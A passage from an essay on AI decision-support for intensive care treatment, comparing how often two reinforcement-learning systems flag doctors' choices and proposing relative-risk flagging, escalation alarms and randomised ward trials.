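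Their system also disagreed with 69.9% of the doctors' decisions, or 64.0% with added rewards for short-term improvement. By comparison, dead-end discovery flagged about 12% of non-survivors' treatments and under 1% of survivors' treatments a day before the end. The rates differ because Liu and colleagues reject any treatment measurably worse than the best option, while Fatemi and colleagues flag only treatments that look dangerous. The narrower test is more useful for ruling out danger, because a doctor who sees objections to seven in ten decisions will probably start to ignore the system or let it make the decisions.

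A designer can improve on the narrower test by comparing each option's risk with that of the alternatives, including less treatment or none. In the two-group example, the severely ill face a 60% risk with light treatment and 40% with strong treatment, so a fixed threshold of 25% flags both. If the system instead flags an option only when its risk is at least 10 percentage points above the lowest available, it flags only light treatment. Applying the same test to undertreatment and overtreatment makes the system less likely to drift towards withholding care.

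A system that compares treatments with each other may flag none of them when they all look dangerous, so it needs a separate alarm for the patient's condition. The alarm should call a senior doctor immediately, and the hospital should never treat it as permission to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues intend their high-risk warnings to be used this way, while there may still be time to act.

A hospital could test such a system without letting it choose any treatment. The hospital could randomise which wards see the flags, then compare deaths and how often doctors reduced or stopped treatment. Counting only the flagged treatments that doctors avoided would miss the patients who died because they received too little treatment.
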